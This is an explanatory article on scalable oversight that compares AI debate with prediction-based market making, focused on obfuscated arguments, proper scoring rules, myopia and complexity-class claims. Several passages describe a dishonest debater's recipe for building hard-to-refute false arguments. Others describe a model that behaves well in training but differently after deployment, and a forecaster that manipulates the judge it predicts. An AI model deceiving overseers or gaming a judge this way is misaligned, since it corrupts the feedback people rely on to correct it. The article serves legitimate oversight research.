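# Whether prediction-based oversight escapes the obfuscated arguments problem of debate

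## Debate, hard-to-refute arguments and scored forecasts

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI models argue for rival answers, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and the verdict supplies the reward that both models learn from. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to give accurate feedback to systems whose work exceeds the time or skill of their overseers. Debate's best-known weakness is the obfuscated argument, which supports a false conclusion and contains a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can feasibly locate. Prediction-based oversight is a loose family of proposals that reward accurate forecasts and rely on argument less or not at all. These proposals appear to avoid the weakness, because a forecaster can put a low probability on a conclusion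 without identifying the step where the argument for it fails.

### The debate protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original protocol in *AI safety via debate*. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters are normally copies of the same model, which improves by debating itself over many questions. Because human time is limited, another model that has learned to imitate human verdicts can do most of the judging, and "judge" below refers to either the human or this model. After training, the debates are no longer necessary. The model can just give its opening answer, which should by then be the answer it could defend.

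The proposal rests on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend many assertions, while the opponent only has to find one bad one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that has written a large software change and a second model that reviews it. The reviewer asserts that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the first model traces the function on that input. The reviewer then disputes what one library call does, the first model cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the installed version is a different one. The judge can look up the version number without having read the code.

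Each disputed claim breaks into subclaims, and one subclaim becomes the topic of the next round. This recursion was supposed to let a weak judge check a large argument. A counting example from *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at the AI company OpenAI in 2019, shows how much work it saves. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She must give a figure for each half of the range, and the figures must add up to nine, so at least one of them is wrong. If she claims five primes up to 10, where there are four, Bob challenges that half. She splits it again, he challenges the part with the wrong count, and within a few rounds she is claiming that a single number is prime when it is not. The judge has only had to add some small numbers and test whether one number is prime. A range of a million would take about twenty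 halvings.

Irving and colleagues proved more generally that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, a judge restricted to polynomial time (computations whose length grows manageably with the size of the question) can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the questions that can be answered with a manageable amount of memory, even if that takes an astronomical number of steps. A judge who sees only one side's answer and evidence can settle questions in NP, where every true answer has a short proof.

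For trained models, the attraction is more practical. A model may reach an answer in a few steps that no human can judge, even though each could be expanded into many steps that a human can judge. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* works through how much writing debate avoids. To take invented numbers, if an argument has 100 such steps and each expands into 100 simpler ones, the full expansion has 10,000 steps. If the debaters expand only the disputed step, they write 200. This works only if the opponent disputes the right step. In the counting game, Bob can always do so, because the theorem puts no limit on what he can compute.

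### The obfuscated arguments problem

Barnes and colleagues tested the protocol with people in every role. Debaters who understood physics argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who did not. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge must decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions or shift the meaning of an ambiguous phrase. New rules, including cross-examination, dealt with much of this. In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved from an earlier round, which cannot know what answer would now be convenient.

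New rules did not fix one kind of failure. Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not identify the flaw.

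In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they had no fix. Researchers already knew that, in theory, the honest side's best play might take too much computation to find. The experiments showed that ordinary debaters, arguing in ordinary language, could deliberately create this situation.

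The clearest illustration comes from testing whether a large number is composite, i.e. has factors other than 1 and itself. Some fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding any of these factors. The simplest uses Fermat's theorem that if *n* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a* to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For example, 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, which shows that 91 is composite without finding its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and runs quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding the factors of such numbers.

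Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a composite number of this size has no factors. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The debater picks a dividing point and asserts that no prime factor lies below it and that none lies above it, choosing the point so that each assertion seems equally likely to be false. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version with many intervals at once, each of which then splits into subintervals.) The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that at least one assertion is false. To say which, it would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and a debater who could work that out reliably in every round could factor the number, so it has to guess. If the range stops at the square root, it contains exactly one of the two factors. The chance of guessing right through twenty successive halvings is then about one in a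 million, and about a thousand halvings remain. When only one candidate is left, the judge divides by it, almost certainly finds that it isn't a factor, and rules for the dishonest debater.

The honest debater also has to defend an argument, which is that the test shows the number is composite and that a proof shows the test is reliable. Its opponent can likewise reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it cannot tell which. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts because it thinks a flaw is unlikely enough, and that the other rejects because it thinks a flaw is too likely. Checking steps barely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

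Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat a sensible judge. The proof is short, and a mistake in it should be far easier to find than a factor, so the objector's failure to find a mistake is some evidence that there isn't one. They were concerned about subjects where the judge can't tell how hard a mistake should be to find. Honest physics arguments also turned out to be long. Two that they laid out had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final subclaim to favour the honest side.

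They also described how to construct a hard-to-refute argument. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each of them in the same way with a new statement. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false. Outside formal logic, the debater looks for subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and have an even chance of being true if it is wrong.

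It is unclear how often this would work in practice. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Barnes said that her team had not robustly shown it by experiment, but had written a number of such arguments and found them convincing. Four years later, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she acknowledged that the recipe might fail for arbitrary claims. If factoring is hard, the number example establishes without any experiment that obfuscated arguments exist, but it gives little indication of how common they are. Developers still have reason to address them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list their absence among the key assumptions behind any claim that debate training has made a system safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes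 avoiding them as an area of active research.

### Robust arguments, soundness and completeness

Some large arguments remain safe to trust. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed paper may be enough to overturn the majority, and his chance of finding it with one check may be only one in 50. The extreme case is the conjunctive argument, which fails if any step fails. The denial of factors and nearly every mathematical proof are conjunctive.

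Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough or robust enough that a random search would find a flaw if one existed. In the terms of the original theorem, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what the judge can decide from PSPACE to MA, roughly the class of questions whose answers have a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full. An ordinary checker could read such a proof directly, so debate's recursion would save no work.

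A judge who cannot tell the two cases apart needs a default rule, and two standard terms describe what each rule gives up. A protocol is *sound* if false claims do not win under it. In the number example, this means that the debater who denies that the number has factors loses. A protocol is *complete* if true claims that the model knows to be true can win, so a debater who has run the fast test can get "this number is composite" accepted.

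In the 2019 experiments, an argument stood unless the opponent exhibited a flaw. Under that rule the false denial of factors wins, so the protocol is not sound. If the judge instead rejects every long conjunctive argument on principle, the denial loses, but so does any honest proof of the same length, and the protocol is no longer complete. In her 2025 comment, Barnes wrote that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a protocol can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might plausibly be obfuscated. Forecasting proposals should be judged on completeness too. A forecaster that answers "probably false" to every intricate argument will rarely endorse a lie, but it will also be of little use on the questions for which people wanted a superhuman adviser.

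### Knowledge from steps and knowledge from data

Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation. The other is learning from data and generalising, as when a physician recognises a disease after seeing many cases of it. Debate was designed to check step-by-step reasoning and works poorly for knowledge learned from data. Obfuscated arguments do the most damage with this second kind of knowledge, because the honest debater may have no compact proof to counter them.

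Barnes gave Filan an example from the physics debates. One debater says that a problem is better approached through conservation of energy than by adding up forces, only because the energy approach has worked better on the problems it has seen. The other debater says the opposite. Under the rules of recursion, the first debater should then claim that its approach did well on each half of its training data, and let the other challenge either claim. An efficient learner could not do this, because it keeps the habit but not the record of the cases that formed it. Human experts are in much the same position. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write down an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify line by line.

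Forecasts are meant to capture this second kind of knowledge. A forecaster states a probability without having to explain how it reached it. Even if the probability rests on intuition, a record of past accuracy can take the place of an argument, provided that the payment rule gives the forecaster a reason to report what it believes.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probability it believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. In the paper's notation, a forecast P incurs a penalty S(P, y) once the outcome y is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes Q cannot lower its expected penalty by reporting anything other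 than Q, and strictly proper if any other report would raise that penalty.

Brier's rule is strictly proper. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the reported probability of "yes" and *y* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8, the possible reports compare as follows.

| Reported probability | Penalty if yes | Penalty if no | Expected penalty at a belief of 0.8 |
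|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Under a squared-error penalty, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for reporting 1. More generally, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term reflects the forecaster's own uncertainty and does not depend on the report. The second is the penalty for misreporting, so the forecaster minimizes the expected total by reporting *q*. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this property to score their predictions. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the same forecaster would expect 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for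 reporting 1, and would therefore do best by exaggerating.

Barnes and Christiano had already encountered this difficulty in debate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who learns the answer and prefers whichever figure was closer will side with the dishonest debater 98% of the time. They therefore scored such claims with a proper scoring rule and trained debaters to maximize expected score instead of wins. This made the debaters' probabilities honest but didn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

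Propriety has two limits. It rewards a forecaster for reporting its belief, whether or not that belief is accurate. It also assumes there is an outcome *y* to score the forecast against. The event or check that fixes *y* is called the resolution, and the mathematics doesn't restrict what it can be. It might be the judge's own final belief (as in market making, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger), an event in the world, or another forecaster's report. In prover-estimator debate, a later variant of the protocol, one model's probabilities for the other's subclaims are tested against one another and finally against human judgment.

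For the 617-digit number, a forecaster that has run the fast test will report a probability close to 1 that factors exist, and its Brier penalty does not depend on whether it can name one. But if the judge's belief determines the score, the judge may still have to evaluate the argument from intervals, and if scoring requires someone to exhibit a factor, the forecast may go unscored indefinitely. It is therefore unclear whether scoring forecasts removes the need to find the flaw or passes that need on to whatever resolves the forecast.

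## The case for forecasting what the judge will believe

Market making keeps debate's weak judge, but the deployed model forecasts what the judge will believe once the arguments are over instead of arguing for an answer. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, presented it as an offshoot of debate, and the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classes it as a variant. Market making might avoid obfuscated arguments because a forecast can stay low despite an impressive argument for a false claim, as long as the forecaster expects the judge to abandon that argument later.

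### The training procedure

The scheme needs two models and a judge. The forecaster (M in the original post) predicts the judge's final belief, and the arguer (Adv) writes messages meant to upset the prediction. In the simplest version the question has a yes-or-no answer, and one round of training goes like this:

1. The forecaster reads the question and any messages so far, and predicts how probable the judge will finally consider "yes".
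2. The arguer writes a message intended to move that forecast as far as possible, in either direction. It can put questions of its own to the forecaster first.
3. The forecaster reads the new message and predicts again.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forecasts stop moving or they reach a fixed number of messages.
5. The judge reads the question and all the messages, and states a final probability.

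In practice, "stop moving" needs a threshold. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tried a simplified version with language models and stopped once the last three forecasts were within 0.2 of one another.

Each model then receives a loss for every step, a number that training reduces. The forecaster's loss is high if its forecast at that step predicted the judge's final probability poorly. The arguer's loss is low if the forecast changed a lot after its message. No forecast follows the last message, so developers either use the judge's final probability instead or run the forecaster once more.

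The puzzle about the melting ice cube with an air bubble in it illustrates this, with invented numbers. The claim is that the water level stays the same, which is true. The arguer first says that the meltwater cannot fill the space the bubble took up, so the level must fall. It then says that floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and that the bubble weighs almost nothing. After reading both messages, the judge gives the claim a probability of 0.92. This example uses Brier's squared penalty as the forecaster's loss.

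| Messages the forecaster has read | Forecast | Forecaster's penalty | Change produced by the next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| The bubble argument | 0.50 | 0.176 | 0.40 |
| The bubble and weight arguments | 0.90 | 0.0004 | Close to 0 |

The forecaster lost most by taking the bubble argument at face value. After enough questions of this kind, it should start near 0.9 and stay there when it sees the bubble argument, because it has learned that a better argument will follow. The arguer then gains nothing from the bubble argument and has no reason to make it.

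After training, developers discard the arguer and deploy the forecaster, which can now read a question and predict what the judge would believe after the exchange, without anyone having to run it. Hubinger doubts that the arguer would be of much use by itself, because its target shifts whenever the forecaster learns from its latest arguments. For open-ended questions, the forecaster assigns a probability to every text the judge might write as a final answer, which language models can do readily, and it can then sample an answer from that distribution.

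### The market analogy

Hubinger arrived at the scheme by thinking about prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. The price of a "yes" share is roughly the market's probability for the event. Suppose a trader can buy shares and then take an action that changes this probability. If the price is *p* and the action will raise the probability to *q*, each dollar spent on "yes" shares brings an expected profit of (*q* − *p*)/*p*. If the action will lower the probability to *q*, each dollar spent on "no" shares brings (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *p*). At a price of $0.40, a trader with $10 expects to make $5 by raising the probability to 0.6, or about $3.33 by lowering it to 0.2. The profit depends only on how far the trader moves the probability, apart from the different rates for raising and lowering it, and Hubinger modeled the arguer's reward on this.

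If the price in such a market is steady, it already reflects actions that nobody has taken yet, because a trader who knew a profitable way to change the event's probability would have bought shares and moved the price. In market making, the event is the judge's final belief and the actions are arguments. A steady forecast should therefore estimate what the judge would think after hearing every argument on every side, which Hubinger calls a sort of reflective equilibrium. He notes that the analogy is imperfect because training runs for a limited number of steps. If training always runs until the forecast settles, he argues, no single further message should change the forecast much, because the arguer would already have sent it.

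"Every argument" has to mean every argument the arguer can find. By definition, the arguer cannot find the exact refutation of an obfuscated argument. The forecast can stay low only if something else would make the judge doubt the argument, such as an equally persuasive case for the opposite answer, or evidence that long arguments of this type are usually wrong.

### Why neither model may look ahead

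The procedure works only if both models are *myopic*, meaning that each cares only about its loss at the current step. Hubinger found that his procedure resembled an older proposal by the researcher Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", which was to pay a liar whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Christiano eventually judged Grace's idea untenable, because a liar who plans ahead would earn the most by splitting the information into ever smaller pieces.

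An arguer can move the forecast more in total by splitting up its evidence. In an invented example, an arguer has two facts in favour of a claim, each of which multiplies the odds by nine, and two facts against it, each of which divides them by nine. The forecast starts at 0.5 and follows the evidence released so far. A myopic arguer releases both favourable facts together, because that produces the largest immediate change, from 0.5 to about 0.99. It then releases both unfavourable facts, and the forecast falls back to 0.5, for a total movement of about 0.98. A patient arguer alternates favourable and unfavourable facts, so the forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back twice, for a total of 1.6. An arguer with hundreds of facts could keep this up for a long time, and a procedure with limited steps might end before the judge had seen the important ones.

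The forecaster must be myopic for a different reason. The judge's final belief can depend on the forecasts themselves, for instance if the arguer quotes them. A forecaster that planned ahead could then choose forecasts that make the judge easier to predict, regardless of what is true. Hubinger wants it to predict accurately without trying to influence what it predicts.

Hubinger counts the requirement as an advantage over debate. Debaters have to plan within a debate but must not plan across debates, or one of them might behave well in training to act differently after deployment. An overseer would therefore have to check how far ahead each debater plans. In market making, the overseer only has to check whether a model plans beyond the current step at all, which Hubinger expects to be considerably easier. He proposes using the forecaster to help with these checks and penalizing signs of planning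 in each model's loss. Nobody has shown that such checks work, and he said in the comments on his post that it was "still pretty unknown" whether they would.

### Reasons to expect an advantage over debate

In a debate on an open-ended question, the judge hears arguments for only two answers. If the two models pick the most convincing answers and both are wrong, neither argues for the right one. In market making, the arguer can propose any answer that would move the forecast, so the forecaster has to account for all the answers it might propose. Hubinger concludes that the result should be closer than debate's to what the judge would believe on full reflection, and that market making should be at least as good as debate at producing the answers people want.

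A forecaster can also use knowledge that it cannot put into words, because its loss does not depend on giving reasons. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) lists this kind of knowledge among debate's open problems. In its experiments, people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read, and they could settle a question by quoting a few lines. The paper suggests that extracting knowledge that cannot be put into words may require other methods. A forecaster that has seen thousands of exchanges may recognise the sort of argument that judges accept at first and later drop.

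Market making's best answer to obfuscated arguments, though a partial one, is that the forecaster has to predict what the judge will believe. If it correctly identifies a claim as true by intuition, it should raise its forecast only as far as the judge will come to agree. The hope is that judges who hear enough arguments mostly end up near the truth, so that identifying the truth is the most reliable way to predict their beliefs.

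Market making can also borrow cross-examination from debate, so that a later message can report what a saved copy of the arguer admitted under questioning. If an earlier message was a lie and the arguer can now prove it, exposing the lie moves the forecast back and earns a large reward. The forecaster should eventually learn that such lies don't change what the judge ends up believing. An obfuscated argument is harder to catch this way, because the arguer may not know which step is false. But it may know that the conclusion is false, and a copy that admitted this would give the judge a reason to doubt the argument without identifying the false step.

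### Summing a long list

In the most detailed criticism of Hubinger's post, a commenter thought that market making could only handle much smaller arguments than debate could. A debate judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better, while the judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the messages alone, with no reason to trust whoever wrote them.

The commenter's example is a list of *N* numbers, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. A debate can settle the sum by repeated halving, as with the count of primes, so a list of 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds. The judge can provisionally accept each unchallenged half, because an opponent who wants to win would have challenged a false one. The arguer in market making has no such opponent, so if it states the sum of half the list, the judge cannot check the figure and should ignore it. The arguer therefore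 has to go through all 1,023 additions, and the length of the exchange grows in proportion to *N*.

Hubinger replied that the arguer could quote the forecaster. Take the list 3, 5, 2, 7, and suppose the forecaster predicts that the judge will settle on a sum of 18. The arguer points out that the forecaster itself gives 8 for the first two numbers and 9 for the last two, and that 8 and 9 make 17. The judge can check that addition. Hubinger has the judge follow a strict rule and listen to only two kinds of argument:

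- The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is *z*, because the forecaster's most likely answers for its two halves are *x* and *y*, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

He then proves by induction that a forecaster must be right about every list if no acceptable argument can change its answers. For a list of one number, the judge can see the number, so the arguer could correct any wrong forecast immediately. Now suppose that the forecaster is right about every list shorter than *n*. For a list of length *n*, the arguer can only quote the forecaster's answers for the two halves. By assumption both are right, so the judge will accept only the right total, and the arguer could gain by correcting any other forecast. The forecaster therefore has to give the right total from the start, however long the list is. The proof depends on the arguer being able to question the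 forecaster freely, so Hubinger changed the procedure in his post to allow this.

Quotation could also help with an argument that nobody can refute directly. In a later reply, Hubinger suggested that the arguer could quote the forecaster's answer to whether the judge should be convinced by a given argument. If the answer is no, the judge has a reason to set the argument aside without knowing which step is wrong. But that answer is itself a forecast of what the judge would conclude about the argument after further messages, so it helps only if something can be found that would lead the judge to distrust the argument.

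### Citations that run in circles

The commenter accepted the proof for sums but not the general method. The proof works for lists because half a list is a smaller problem than the whole, and the halving ends at single numbers that the judge can read. Many claims have no obvious smaller case. Suppose the forecaster believes that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. The arguer can defend each equation by citing the other, because the algebra linking them is valid even though both are false. A judge would notice this with single digits, but might miss it in long equations where each rearrangement is easy to check and the equation as a whole is not.

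In a debate, the opponent can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to fit in the transcript. Another participant in the thread suggested handling longer circles by deducting from a debater's score each time they ask to expand a claim. A debater who kept expanding claims without ever reaching one that was independently supported would then lose. If a market-making transcript contains only a single citation, the judge doesn't see what supports the quoted answer.

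Hubinger thought that, for any claim a computer could settle, the judge could at least in theory insist on arguments that lead to smaller cases. The commenter compared this to saying that a person could in theory write down a perfect statement of everything they want. A third participant defended the method by arguing that a half-trained forecaster is more likely to be right about simple cases, and that a judge who knows this will give more weight to arguments that build up from them. To add up a list, for example, the arguer might say that the last number is 12, that the forecaster gives 143 for the rest, and that the total is therefore 155. As training continued, correct answers would spread from short lists to longer ones. But the participant conceded that the idea is much less natural outside computation, where it may be unclear which cases are simpler.

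Errors can spread upward too. Another commenter pointed out that on a long enough problem, a forecaster that is usually right will probably make a mistake somewhere, and the scheme may then fail to reward the correct answer. Summing 1,024 numbers by repeatedly halving the list involves 2,047 answers, counting the single numbers. If each answer adds a new mistake one time in a thousand and every mistake passes up to the total, the total is right only about 13% of the time.

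Nobody has settled how much circles matter in practice. The first commenter conceded that a true claim usually has many arguments for it, and that these are unlikely to all fail in a way that supports the same wrong answer. Both sides wanted to see experiments. Work on scalable oversight began with questions such as whether a research plan is sound or a new system is safe to deploy. These look more like the cases without an obvious smaller version than like lists of numbers.

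### What the complexity claims assume

The commenter and Hubinger both framed their positions in terms of complexity classes, as the original debate paper had. The commenter held that market making corresponded to NP, since the judge has to read a full proof, while debate reached PSPACE. Hubinger ranked several schemes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) and a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), and placed market making well above NP.

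| Scheme | Class | Questions it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Market making without quotation (the commenter's estimate) | NP | True answers have a short proof that the judge can read |
| Debate | PSPACE | A manageable amount of memory is enough to find the answer |
| Market making with quotation | EXP | A computation of up to exponential length finds the answer |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | True answers have a proof of up to exponential length |
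| Market making with quotation and pointers | R | A computer can settle the question in some finite time |

Pointers are short references to texts of any length, so the judge can handle a small piece of a huge object without reading all of it. The proof for R resembles the proof for sums. Any question in R has a computation that eventually stops with an answer. The judge checks one step of this computation and accepts the forecaster's answer about the rest, which is one step shorter. The last step is short enough to check directly, and the induction works backwards from there.

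Hubinger says a scheme reaches a class of problems if, for every problem in it, the judge has a workable strategy under which the best possible model always gives the right answer. This is different from the judge being able to verify the answer. The definition also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on problems of manageable size and can consult the model during training, that the models have unlimited computing power, and that training finds the best possible model. One commenter objected that no physical machine could meet these conditions, so the proofs don't show whether the models that developers actually train would be safe. Another replied that results about ideal behaviour are still worth having, just as people trust a learning algorithm more when someone has proved that it would succeed with unlimited resources.

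The ranking assumes unlimited computing power, which removes the obfuscated arguments problem from debate as well. So the ranking gives no reason to think that market making handles obfuscated arguments better than debate does.

The 617-digit number shows what can go wrong when the forecaster has limits. Suppose the forecaster has the result of the fast test, which shows that factors exist. The arguer divides the range up to the square root into a thousand intervals, each with a one in a thousand chance, by the forecaster's estimate, of containing the smaller factor. For every interval, the forecaster's most likely answer is that it contains no factor. The arguer quotes all thousand answers, of which 999 are right, and a judge who combined them the way Hubinger's judge combines sums would conclude that the number is prime. The forecaster's probabilities add up to one expected factor, but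 a rule that passes on only the most likely answers loses that information.

### How close trained debate comes to market making

Michael and colleagues doubt that market making would differ much in practice from their own form of debate, though they identify two differences. Their judges chose between two fixed answers, whereas market making covers all possible answers. Their debaters aimed to win by the end of the debate, while the arguer in market making aims to move the forecast on its current turn.

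They think both differences could shrink in training. Debaters who learn to generate the answers they defend, instead of receiving them, should tend towards the answer that market making would reach. As for the second difference, developers who train debaters by reinforcement learning would probably want a value function, a model that predicts the outcome of an unfinished debate, so that they can reward each turn without waiting for the end. A value function does nearly the same job as the forecaster, and a debater who gains by improving its predicted chances has nearly the same aim as the arguer.

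A short calculation supports their second point. Suppose the predicted probability of a verdict for "yes" goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.6 and finally to 0.8. If the debater arguing for "yes" receives the change at each step as its reward, it gets 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2. The total is 0.3, the final probability minus the starting one. Rewarding the debater each turn therefore gives it the same total as rewarding it at the end, but sooner. In market making, the arguer's reward is the size of each change regardless of direction, so it can switch sides between turns. This difference is why the arguer must be myopic, but the rewards in both schemes are based on the judge's final belief.

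Hubinger's own claims for his scheme are similar. He wrote that it shares many of debate's potential problems, including that false arguments may convince the judge more than true ones do. In the discussion he said that market making probably settles on better answers than debate because it isn't limited to two sides, but added "I don't believe that very strongly". He most valued its potential to get a similar result from models that don't plan ahead.

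## The objection that the judge cannot be persuaded

In market making, the forecast for a false claim stays low only if the judge will eventually abandon the argument for it. When that argument is obfuscated, neither model can find the refutation that should make the judge abandon it. A judge is unpersuadable if no feasible argument will move their final belief toward the truth. The objection is that obfuscated arguments can make even a sensible judge unpersuadable, and that an accurate forecast then reflects the judge's error or ignorance.

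### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose, for example, that an argument has 1,000 steps. Every step is sound if the conclusion is true, but exactly one is flawed if it is false, and neither model knows which. The arguer can reply by checking ten steps in front of the judge, but it has to choose them blindly, so it has a 1% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. The forecaster knows whether the conclusion is true, perhaps from something like the fast test for composite numbers, but its training rewards it only for predicting the judge.

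A *trusting* judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a flaw, the rule used in the 2019 debate experiments. In 99 cases out of 100, this judge ends up assigning a false claim a probability of 1, and in the other case a probability of 0. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier penalty is the average, 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. So a forecaster that has correctly classified the claim as false does best by reporting 0.99.

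A *dismissive* judge ignores every argument that is too long to check and keeps their initial belief, here 0.5. The accurate forecast of the judge's belief is then 0.5 whether the claim is true or false. One of Hubinger's proofs in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses a similar judge, who returns an empty answer to any input too large to comprehend. That works in the proof because a chain of smaller, checkable questions leads to the right answer, but the 1,000-step argument has no such chain.

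A *calibrated* judge knows that half of all such arguments are honest and weighs the evidence correctly. Out of 200 arguments, all 100 honest ones pass the ten checks, as do an average of 99 of the 100 dishonest ones. An argument that passes is honest with probability 100/199, or about 0.5025. If the claim is true, the checks cannot find a flaw, so the judge always ends at 0.5025, which is the accurate forecast. If the claim is false, the judge ends at 0.5025 in 99% of cases and at 0 in the rest, so the accurate forecast is 0.99 × 0.5025, or about 0.4975.

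| Judge | Forecast for a true claim | Forecast for a false claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Dismissive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.005 |

The forecaster predicts as well as anyone could in all three cases, and the calibrated judge makes no mistake either. The forecasts are still nearly useless, because the forecaster's knowledge can affect the judge only through the ten checks.

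Adding a rival argument changes little. Suppose the arguer also presents a 1,000-step argument for the opposite answer, exactly one of the two arguments contains a flaw, and the replies check ten steps of each. The calibrated judge stays at 0.5 unless a check exposes the flaw, and the forecasts become 0.505 and 0.495.

### What so small a gap means for training

If forecasts were exact, a gap of 0.005 would be enough, because a developer could read every forecast above 0.5 as "true" and every forecast below it as "false". But getting a model to learn such a small difference is difficult.

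Over equal numbers of true and false claims, a forecaster given the answers has an average Brier penalty only about 0.000006 lower than an uninformed forecaster that always reports 0.5. Its penalty still averages about 0.00125, roughly 200 times that difference, because it can't predict which false claims the checks will expose. On the 99% of false claims where the checks find nothing, its penalty is four times the uninformed forecaster's. It makes up for this mainly on the 1% where the checks find the flaw.

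Small quirks in the judge would matter more than this. If clear prose makes judges one percentage point more confident, style moves their final belief twice as far as truth does. When half the arguments are clearly written, a forecaster gains about four times as much from recognising style as from knowing the answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some evidence that language models already take the judge into account. In its experiments, the judge had a persona, such as a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice, and the models chose which side to defend. They tended to pick the side that suited the persona over the one that matched their own prior beliefs.

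Checking more steps would widen the gap. If the replies cover a fraction *k* of the steps, the calibrated judge ends at 1/(2 − *k*) when no flaw turns up, and the forecast for a false claim is (1 − *k*)/(2 − *k*).

| Steps checked out of 1,000 | Forecast for a true claim | Forecast for a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 500 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 900 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
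| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts become informative only when the checks cover a large part of the argument. As Barnes and Christiano observe, a developer who can check that much doesn't need a complicated protocol.

It would also help if a false conclusion required more flawed steps. If it required 100 instead of one, ten checks would find at least one flaw about 65% of the time, and the forecasts would be about 0.74 and 0.26.

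### Asking the forecaster about each step

The judge could ask the forecaster about every step. The judge can check any single step, so a forecast of the judge's belief about that step should be close to the probability that the step is sound. But if the forecaster answers 0.999 for each of the 1,000 steps, the judge can infer almost nothing about whether the whole argument is sound, because that depends on how the possible flaws are related.

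| Relation between the possible flaws | Probability that all 1,000 steps are sound |
|---|---|
| Exactly one step is flawed, and each is equally likely to be the one | 0 |
| Each step is sound or flawed independently of the others | 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37 |
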